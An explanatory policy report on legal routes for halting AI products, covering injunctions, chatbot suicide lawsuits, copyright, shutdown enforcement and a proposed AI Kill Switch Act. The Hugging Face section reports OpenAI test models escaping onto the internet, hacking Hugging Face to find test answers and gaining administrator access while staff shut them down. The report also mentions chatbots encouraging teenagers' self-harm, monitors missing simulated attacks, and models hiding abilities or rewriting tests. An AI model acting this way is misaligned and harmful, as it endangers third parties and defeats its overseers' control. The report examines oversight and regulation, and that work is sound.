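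Ofcom could act if people used Plover to create illegal posts on a social network, but it probably could not act on a private conversation about a hospital's firewall. Plover would not need a medical or driving permit either. When US officials became worried about Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities, they turned to export law, though it was doubtful that even this law fit the case.

Unlike most AI laws, data protection law can apply to training inside a company. Regulators in Ireland and Brazil both intervened over training without waiting for a company to release a new model. But they could do so only because the training used personal data, and a company that removed this data could still train its model to be better at hacking.

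Copying the permit system for driverless cars would not be simple either. The DMV licenses cars for a particular task and can study their collisions, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Its developer can test for known dangers such as hacking, but a regulator would first have to decide which abilities to test and how much risk to accept.

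## When can a court order an AI product to stop?

A court can order an AI product to stop if someone with a legal claim against its maker shows that money would not be an adequate remedy. No court is publicly known to have taken a widely used AI model offline, although nobody publishes a full count. Judges have instead blocked particular features, one customer's account and the use of certain song lyrics. More often, companies have changed their products because they feared having to pay damages. Since 2025, two leading chatbot companies have restricted what children can do on their services after bereaved parents sued them.

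### Who can ask for an order?

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get one from a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy. A past injury alone is not enough, because an injunction controls future conduct. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. He could still claim damages.

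The same reasoning is a problem for parents whose child has died after using a chatbot. They may have a good claim for damages but face no future injury of their own that an injunction could prevent. Some sue in state courts, which have their own rules on standing.

State attorneys general can seek an injunction more easily than private plaintiffs, because consumer protection laws generally let them sue on the public's behalf without having suffered harm themselves.

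### The four-part test

A preliminary injunction applies while a case is still going on. The Supreme Court set out the federal test in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a dispute over whether naval sonar exercises would harm whales. The plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships favours it;
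4. the order is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court rejected a looser version of the second part, under which a mere possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. This makes it harder for anyone worried about a rare disaster to get a court order.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Plover, also runs a companion chatbot called Wren. A mother finds that Wren has encouraged her 15-year-old son to hurt himself, and he has been in hospital. She asks a federal court to suspend Wren for everyone until the trial.

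She first has to show that she will probably win. She argues that Wren's design is defective because it does not check ages or end conversations about self-harm. Her son's chat logs are strong evidence of what Wren wrote. But Larkfield replies that he was depressed before he downloaded the app, and that Wren's messages are speech that the US Constitution protects.

The second part is easier in one respect, because no payment can undo a death. But she has taken away her son's phone, so Larkfield argues that he is unlikely to use Wren again. Her case would be stronger if he had since used Wren on a friend's phone.

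On the third part, the judge compares the danger to her son with the harm to Larkfield, which would lose all its income from Wren. Closing a service with two million users to protect one boy would be hard to justify. On the fourth part, the judge considers those users. Some are children at similar risk, but most are adults who want to keep using the service.

The mother would probably not get the suspension, but she would have a much better chance with a narrower order, such as one requiring the company to block her son and end conversations about self-harm with any user who seems to be under 18. This would also reduce the security she might have to provide. Federal judges can require a plaintiff to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrong, and few parents could cover a whole company's lost income.

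To get a final injunction, the plaintiff would have to win the case, not just show that she was likely to win. She would still need to persuade the judge that damages were inadequate and that an order was fair and in the public interest. The order could then last indefinitely.

### What have courts actually stopped?

| Product | What the court blocked | What the order left alone | Latest known stage |
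|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet browser, US | Its AI assistant's use of Amazon's shop | The rest of the browser | Appeal court cancelled the order in August 2026 |
| Grok, Netherlands | Sexual images of Dutch residents without their consent, and child abuse images | Grok's other functions, if it complied | Urgent order of March 2026 |
| ChatGPT, California | One man's account | Everyone else's account | Temporary order until 6 May 2026 |
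| OpenAI's Sora video generator, US | The name "cameo" for its features | The features themselves | Preliminary injunction of February 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Germany | Use of nine song lyrics | Almost everything else | Under appeal |

Two of these orders changed very little. In the Sora trademark case, OpenAI only had to change a name, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The other order concerned the ChatGPT account of a man whose former girlfriend feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended the account a day before she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it. But she got the order within days, which shows that a court can act quickly when the danger is specific and the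 request is small.

The Comet case shows that an injunction against an AI product may not last. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet's assistant, which can shop for its user, was entering Amazon's site without permission. MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* reports that on 9 March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon would probably win under an anti-hacking law, and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site and destroy the data it had collected. A court later lifted the order temporarily.

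The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused that order and cancelled it on 4 August. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court concluded that the user, with the tool's help, was the one accessing Amazon's site, so Amazon was unlikely to win.

The judges also thought the other three parts of the test favoured Perplexity, partly because an injunction would hold back an emerging technology (Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*). Almost any AI company could make that argument, but it would carry less weight against a threat to someone's life than against Amazon's commercial complaint. The court also limited its ruling to the facts before it.

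### An urgent order in Amsterdam

Courts outside the United States use different tests. English judges ask whether there is a serious question to try and whether damages would be enough, then consider which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Dutch judges can grant urgent relief if the claimant cannot reasonably wait for a full trial, after provisionally assessing the case and weighing both sides' interests. Dutch law also lets a foundation sue to protect other people, which would often be harder in an American federal court.

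Offlimits, a Dutch centre that works against online sexual abuse, used this procedure over Grok's sexual images. It went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). The Amsterdam court ruled on 26 March 2026, 87 days after xAI launched the image-editing feature. Ofcom and the European Commission had still not finished their investigations in early December.

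A Dutch court banned the use of Grok to generate images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, or to produce child abuse images. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make such images, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Each company that disobeys must pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026)). The ban on offering Grok is probably a stronger threat than the fines, because they stop growing after 100 days and a company as rich as xAI could afford to pay the maximum and keep disobeying.

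Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The order protects only Dutch residents, so X could in theory comply by identifying them in pictures, but that would be much harder than turning the feature off everywhere.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the most important American case on harm to users. She sued Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Courthouse News, she asked for damages and more safety measures. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case, and pointed out that courts had rejected similar claims over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

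In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its chatbots' output was speech, while leaving open that it could be. In her view, the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together express something, as speech does.

Conway also decided that the app could count as a product, so Garcia could use the law on defective goods. This applied only to claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, and not to the ideas in its conversations. The distinction would also matter for an injunction, because a judge can order age checks without deciding what a chatbot may discuss.

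Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a civil liberties group, calls the judge's analysis cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, also argues that she got the question wrong. They have a point about listeners, who may want to read an answer whether or not a human wrote it. But even if chatbot output is speech, a company may still be liable for an app's design.

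No appeal court decided the issue in this case, so later judges have no binding ruling to follow. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, along with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026)). The settlements spared the families years of litigation. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

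### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The chat logs give both sides an unusually complete record of what ChatGPT wrote, but they cannot show what Adam would have done without it, which is the harder part of proving causation.

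More families sued, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to group twelve California cases, including the Raines', under one judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Grouping the cases should avoid contradictory rulings, but the judge put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)).

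In April a federal judge refused to pause another case, whose plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. None of these cases is publicly known to have reached a verdict. OpenAI has replaced its main model several times since Adam's death, so any eventual ruling against the company would concern a version of ChatGPT that few people still use.

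### Character.AI shuts out children, then runs out of money

On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The change took effect by 25 November, and until then the company limited these users to two hours a day. No court had ordered the change. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company cited questions from regulators and that several families were suing it at the time.

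This is the clearest case of legal pressure taking an AI product away from a large group of users. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because the FTC was also investigating how chatbots affect children. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs, called the change a "good first step" but objected that the company had kept features that make people of any age emotionally dependent on its characters.

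Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company would have been in financial trouble even without the lawsuits. It spent about $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court documents cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

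Two days later a group of state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with child safety and privacy. Kentucky had already sued the company, and the states' notice drew on Kentucky's complaint (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) reports that by November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data and wanted the court to change the terms of the auction.

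The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer. That meets part of the attorneys general's objection, though the company did not say the term was a response to them. Adults' chat histories will transfer with the platform. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

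Bankruptcy can also reduce the value of damages. It automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and people with unresolved claims may have to share the remaining assets with other creditors. Character.AI had debts of more than $50 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*), about as much as its two successful bidders offered in total.

### Can authors have a model destroyed?

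US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of illegal copies and of the equipment used to make them. In 2023 The New York Times asked for such an order against OpenAI's and Microsoft's models, arguing that they contained its articles. No American court is publicly known to have ordered a company to destroy or withdraw a leading model over copyright.

One reason is that courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which would make it legal without permission. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), a March post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, predicted that only one of the pending cases would produce a ruling on this that year. Judges also doubt that the harm is irreparable. For this reason, a federal judge in March 2025 refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's use of their lyrics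 in training. Authors and publishers can usually accept a licence fee, which makes it harder for them to argue that money would not compensate them.

Settlements have had a greater effect than court orders. Anthropic agreed to filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics owned by the music publishers suing it. In 2025 it also agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The cost of a lawsuit can also end a product. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that made an AI tool for legal research, closed in early 2021 while Thomson Reuters was suing it, four years before the judge ruled on fair use.

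European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model contains copies of the works used to train it. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that a model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures. Days later a Munich court disagreed in a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT. It granted the German music rights group GEMA an injunction, damages and disclosure of information, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

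The German ruling covers only nine songs, and OpenAI's appeal is pending at Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The ruling's reasoning could still support a much more drastic order. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing lyrics, but if the weights contain an illegal copy, the developer might have to retrain the model or withdraw it from Germany. The London ruling does not give copyright owners this argument.

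### Musk tries to undo OpenAI's conversion

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned who should control the company, not whether a particular model was safe. Musk, a co-founder who had given $38 million, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to make money. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to pause OpenAI's conversion but offered a fast trial, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025). OpenAI completed the conversion that October, six months before the trial began.

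By then Musk was asking the court to dismantle the for-profit company and remove Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

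Even if Musk had won his lawsuit against OpenAI, the victory would not have directly stopped any model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more by negotiating, since their agreements gave OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt a release. The lawsuit did produce useful information, including Zico Kolter's testimony about the committee's work.

### Does the threat of damages deter reckless releases?

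Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, but supporters of liability argue that the prospect of paying for harm gives developers a reason to test more carefully before release, even if no regulator has examined the model. Liability also does not require legislators to predict the danger. No law on AI companions existed when Garcia sued, but she could still bring a case under the ordinary rules on defective products. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supported her lawsuit, argues that treating AI as a product gives injured people a clear way to hold companies responsible.

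The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI support this argument, though both came after children had died. Liability can also apply to conduct that most AI rules don't cover. For example, the class action over the Hugging Face break-in concerns models that OpenAI was still testing.

The deterrent is weaker for rare disasters. A hospital worried about Plover's hacking ability would struggle to get an injunction before an attack, because it could not show that it was likely to be the victim, even if an attack on some hospital was almost certain. After an attack, it would have to prove that Plover made a real difference, and Larkfield would blame the criminal who used it.

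A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose Larkfield is worth $2 billion and Plover has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but Larkfield can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it hopes to earn $300 million from Plover, releasing the model makes financial sense, even though the expected damage exceeds the profit. Larger developers could pay for more of the damage, so liability deters them more, but no payment would compensate patients who died during the attack.

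## Can a shutdown order be carried out?

A company can shut down a hosted model within hours of an order, because the model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners control. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even an order that works can cause harm if hospitals or banks rely on the model.

### Switching off a hosted model

The best-documented example is 12 June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for everyone because it could not tell foreign users from Americans.

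The provider starts by making its servers refuse requests, but other companies may also be selling access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 through the Claude Platform on AWS and its own service, Amazon Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Microsoft's Foundry and the programming tool GitHub Copilot also offered it. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that all of these services lost the model at once. If one reseller had kept the model running, its customers would have been largely unaffected by the order.

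Sessions already running ended in errors, and new ones went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, Noqta (2026) reported that customers' programs written to call Fable 5 got errors until their developers changed them. Customers whose software already worked with several models could move to Opus 4.8 more easily, as cloudmagazin (2026) pointed out.

Stopping an agent abruptly is riskier than stopping a chat. An agent halted halfway through moving patient records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. It may also have started programs on other computers, or obtained passwords, that keep working after the model stops. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts an agent and blocks its credentials. An operator can use it on a single request, session or agent, or on a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build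 AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

The provider still has the weights after a shutdown. An order that restricts customers' access may leave employees free to use the model, as the June directive did for Anthropic's American staff. Deleting the weights would prevent that, but it would also destroy evidence and make a mistaken order impossible to reverse. A company can instead encrypt the weights and restrict who can access them.

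### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Suppose Larkfield had published the weights of Plover, its imaginary model that can help break into hospital networks, and 10,000 people had downloaded them before a regulator ordered Larkfield to withdraw them. Larkfield could take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same. New users would then have no official source.

The 10,000 copies would still work as before. Larkfield cannot disable them remotely because they run without contacting it, and it may not know who has them. Their owners can pass them on, or retrain them to remove the safeguards. A bank would probably stop using its copy if the order made further use unlawful, but criminals, the people the regulator was most worried about, would not.

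The best time to stop an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. Even then, another developer may soon release something similar. OpenAI predicted in August 2026 that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon match the hacking abilities of its own research models. Georgetown University researchers Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn argue in CSET's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that blocking access to advanced models is not a sustainable defence, and they call for a long-term national cybersecurity strategy.

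### Who else can cut off a model?

If the developer refuses to act, or cannot, a government may turn to the companies that connect it to its users.

| Company | What it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Models running on its computers, including customers' copies of open-weight models | Other clouds and privately owned computers |
| Model-hosting site | New downloads from its own pages | Existing copies and other sites |
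| App store | New installations | The service's website, and usually apps already on phones |
| Internet provider | Ordinary access to a website or service | Users who route their traffic through another country, and models running offline |
| Payment firm | Subscriptions and other sales | Free use, and payments by other means |

Cloud companies have the most direct control. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so many users rent computers to run them. But a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, so an order may have to identify the customer's account.

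Payment firms are a weaker point of control. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which lost much of its income but stayed online. A free chatbot, or one with a rich owner, could run for a long time without customer payments.

All these companies matter more when the developer is abroad. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, but an American app store or cloud company with an office in Italy could hardly say the same. National blocks, such as Indonesia's on Grok, also work without the developer's consent, but people can get round many of them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Blocks can still deter casual users, but they will not stop a determined hacker.

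In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a more ambitious method, using AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Such chips could make a shutdown order enforceable even on privately owned computers. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against tampering, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. The scheme would not affect ordinary chips already in use.

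### When stopping the model does harm

Suppose a hospital uses Plover to sort 900 patient referrals a day by urgency, and its staff can sort only 300 by hand. If Plover goes offline and the hospital has no substitute, the backlog of unsorted referrals grows by 600 a day and reaches 4,200 within a week, including some for patients who will need urgent treatment.

An older model could take over, but the hospital would need to have tested it on referrals beforehand. Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, but an order covering all of a provider's models, or a cloud company's whole AI service, could remove the substitute along with the original. Greenberg Traurig noted after the June directive that customers may have built a model into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a company may not know everything that will stop.

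Partial measures can reduce this harm. A provider can suspend the accounts involved in an attack, disable one capability, or limit how much people can use the model or how fast it runs. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a filter that sends one kind of hacking request to an older model, so a hospital could use Fable 5 for referrals with the filter on.

Each of these measures has weaknesses. A filter helps only if users cannot get past it, and suspending an account helps only if the attacker cannot open another. Throttling only delays an attack. If an attack needs 20 hours of a model's work, running the model at a tenth of its normal speed would stretch that to 200 hours, or just over eight days. That might be long enough to repair the hospital's network, but the same limit would slow the hospital's referrals. If a model is already causing serious damage, stopping it completely may still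 be safer.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and, more importantly, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models escaped onto the internet and searched for the answers to their test. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke into its systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July.

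Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a pattern in the alerts that its security software sorts with a language model. Staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

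Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. That got the intruder out of its systems, but the company did not know whose models were responsible and could not switch them off. It disclosed the attack on 16 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, which were still running, turned back to OpenAI's own network, where an alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and disclosed the link on 21 July. In an update to its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and blocked researchers from using it.

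OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested its own monitoring system with 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reported that the system missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those results come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the monitoring may have improved since.

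### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran brought the AI Kill Switch Act before the House of Representatives. They cited the incident, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. A company would be covered if it offered such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt.

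Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require graduated measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup.

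Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism;
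- a loss-of-control scenario.

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, undermines monitoring or gets hold of its own weights without permission. The basic definition is very broad and might cover a programming agent that is told to fix a fault but instead rewrites the test so that the fault no longer shows.

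If the homeland security secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must preserve the weights and usage records, warn operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed the order. Homeland Security must then verify that the company has obeyed and report to Congress.

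Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the secretary orders Larkfield to shut down Plover. Larkfield has until 3 March to ask the secretary to reconsider, but Plover stays off in the meantime. If Larkfield asks on 3 March, the secretary has until 8 March to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Larkfield can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington by 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

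After giving a company notice and the opportunity for a hearing, the secretary could fine it up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both maximum fines exceed the daily revenue of a company earning the minimum $500 million a year from its system, which is about $1.4 million, so such a company would have a strong reason to obey. For a company earning $20 billion a year, the maximum emergency fine would be a little over a third of daily revenue. Homeland Security could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could sue.

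In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Would it have worked in June or July?

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, cites the June directive as an argument for his bill. He writes that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. But his bill would probably not have allowed an order against Fable 5. Homeland Security could act only after a covered incident, and a researcher tricking a model into finding software flaws does not clearly count as one. The revenue test, read literally, would also have excluded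 Fable 5, because the model was three days old and had earned nothing in the previous year. Homeland Security could fix the revenue test when it updated the bill's definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment.

The bill also fits the July incident poorly. The main model was never available to customers, and the break-in began during a test, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. Homeland Security could argue that the exemption for testing ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as happening "in a controlled environment". But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. Congress could settle this by stating that an escape from a test counts as an incident, and by covering internal models.

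### Is the switch itself dangerous?

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the required shutdown capability a backdoor that attackers would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was a US government encryption device from 1993 with built-in access for the authorities, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The article argues that as AI agents spread into banks, power grids and water systems, a mandatory off switch would put a point of failure into all of them.

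The comparison is weak for hosted models, because a company that runs a model can already stop it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter, though no law required a switch. The bill would also have officials order the company to act instead of giving them direct access. The concern would be more reasonable if the rules led companies to build one central control for everything they run, since an intruder who reached it could cause a huge outage. A company could reduce that risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown and by testing its backups.

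Another question in the article is why a foreign government would use American agents that Washington can have switched off. Foreign customers already worried about this after June, when they lost access to Fable 5 without any such law. Clear conditions for a shutdown might reassure some of them, but others would still prefer a model they can run themselves.

Others worry about misuse. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that a shutdown power can be misused for political or commercial ends if too few people hold it, and can be useless in an emergency if too many share it. The bill's requirements for an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress are stricter than the conditions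 on the June directive. But its broad definition of loss of control would leave the secretary a lot of discretion, and it would not repeal the export powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

A more capable model might also resist being switched off. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters on the same day that staff began stopping them. Such access could help a model interfere with a shutdown, so the controls need to be on systems the model cannot reach. A law can require companies to have an off switch, but they would still have to test whether it works against a model that is trying to avoid shutdown.

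Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change the models however they like after downloading them, but he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. Some users have good reasons to want a model that nobody else can turn off. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and a hospital that had lost its hosted model to a shutdown order might decide to do the same.

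## Who oversees the officials, and what part can the public play?

Courts and legislatures oversee the officials who can halt an AI model, but they have little control over US export orders and even less over an official who does nothing. Members of the public can complain, report incidents, sue over their own injuries and try to persuade the people in charge, but they have no right to a decision on whether a dangerous model stays in use.

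### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main court test of officials' power over an AI company began with a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic kept these bans because it thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

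On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

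The public could still use Claude. But Anthropic told a court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that has seen this may hesitate to refuse an official's request to delay a model.

### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a risky supplier. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either before this dispute. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under the broader law.

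| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Contracts it can affect | The Pentagon's | Potentially all federal contracts |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge temporarily blocks the government's actions | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation illegal | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
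| Latest known step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, since the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation under section 3252. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but her final judgment cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

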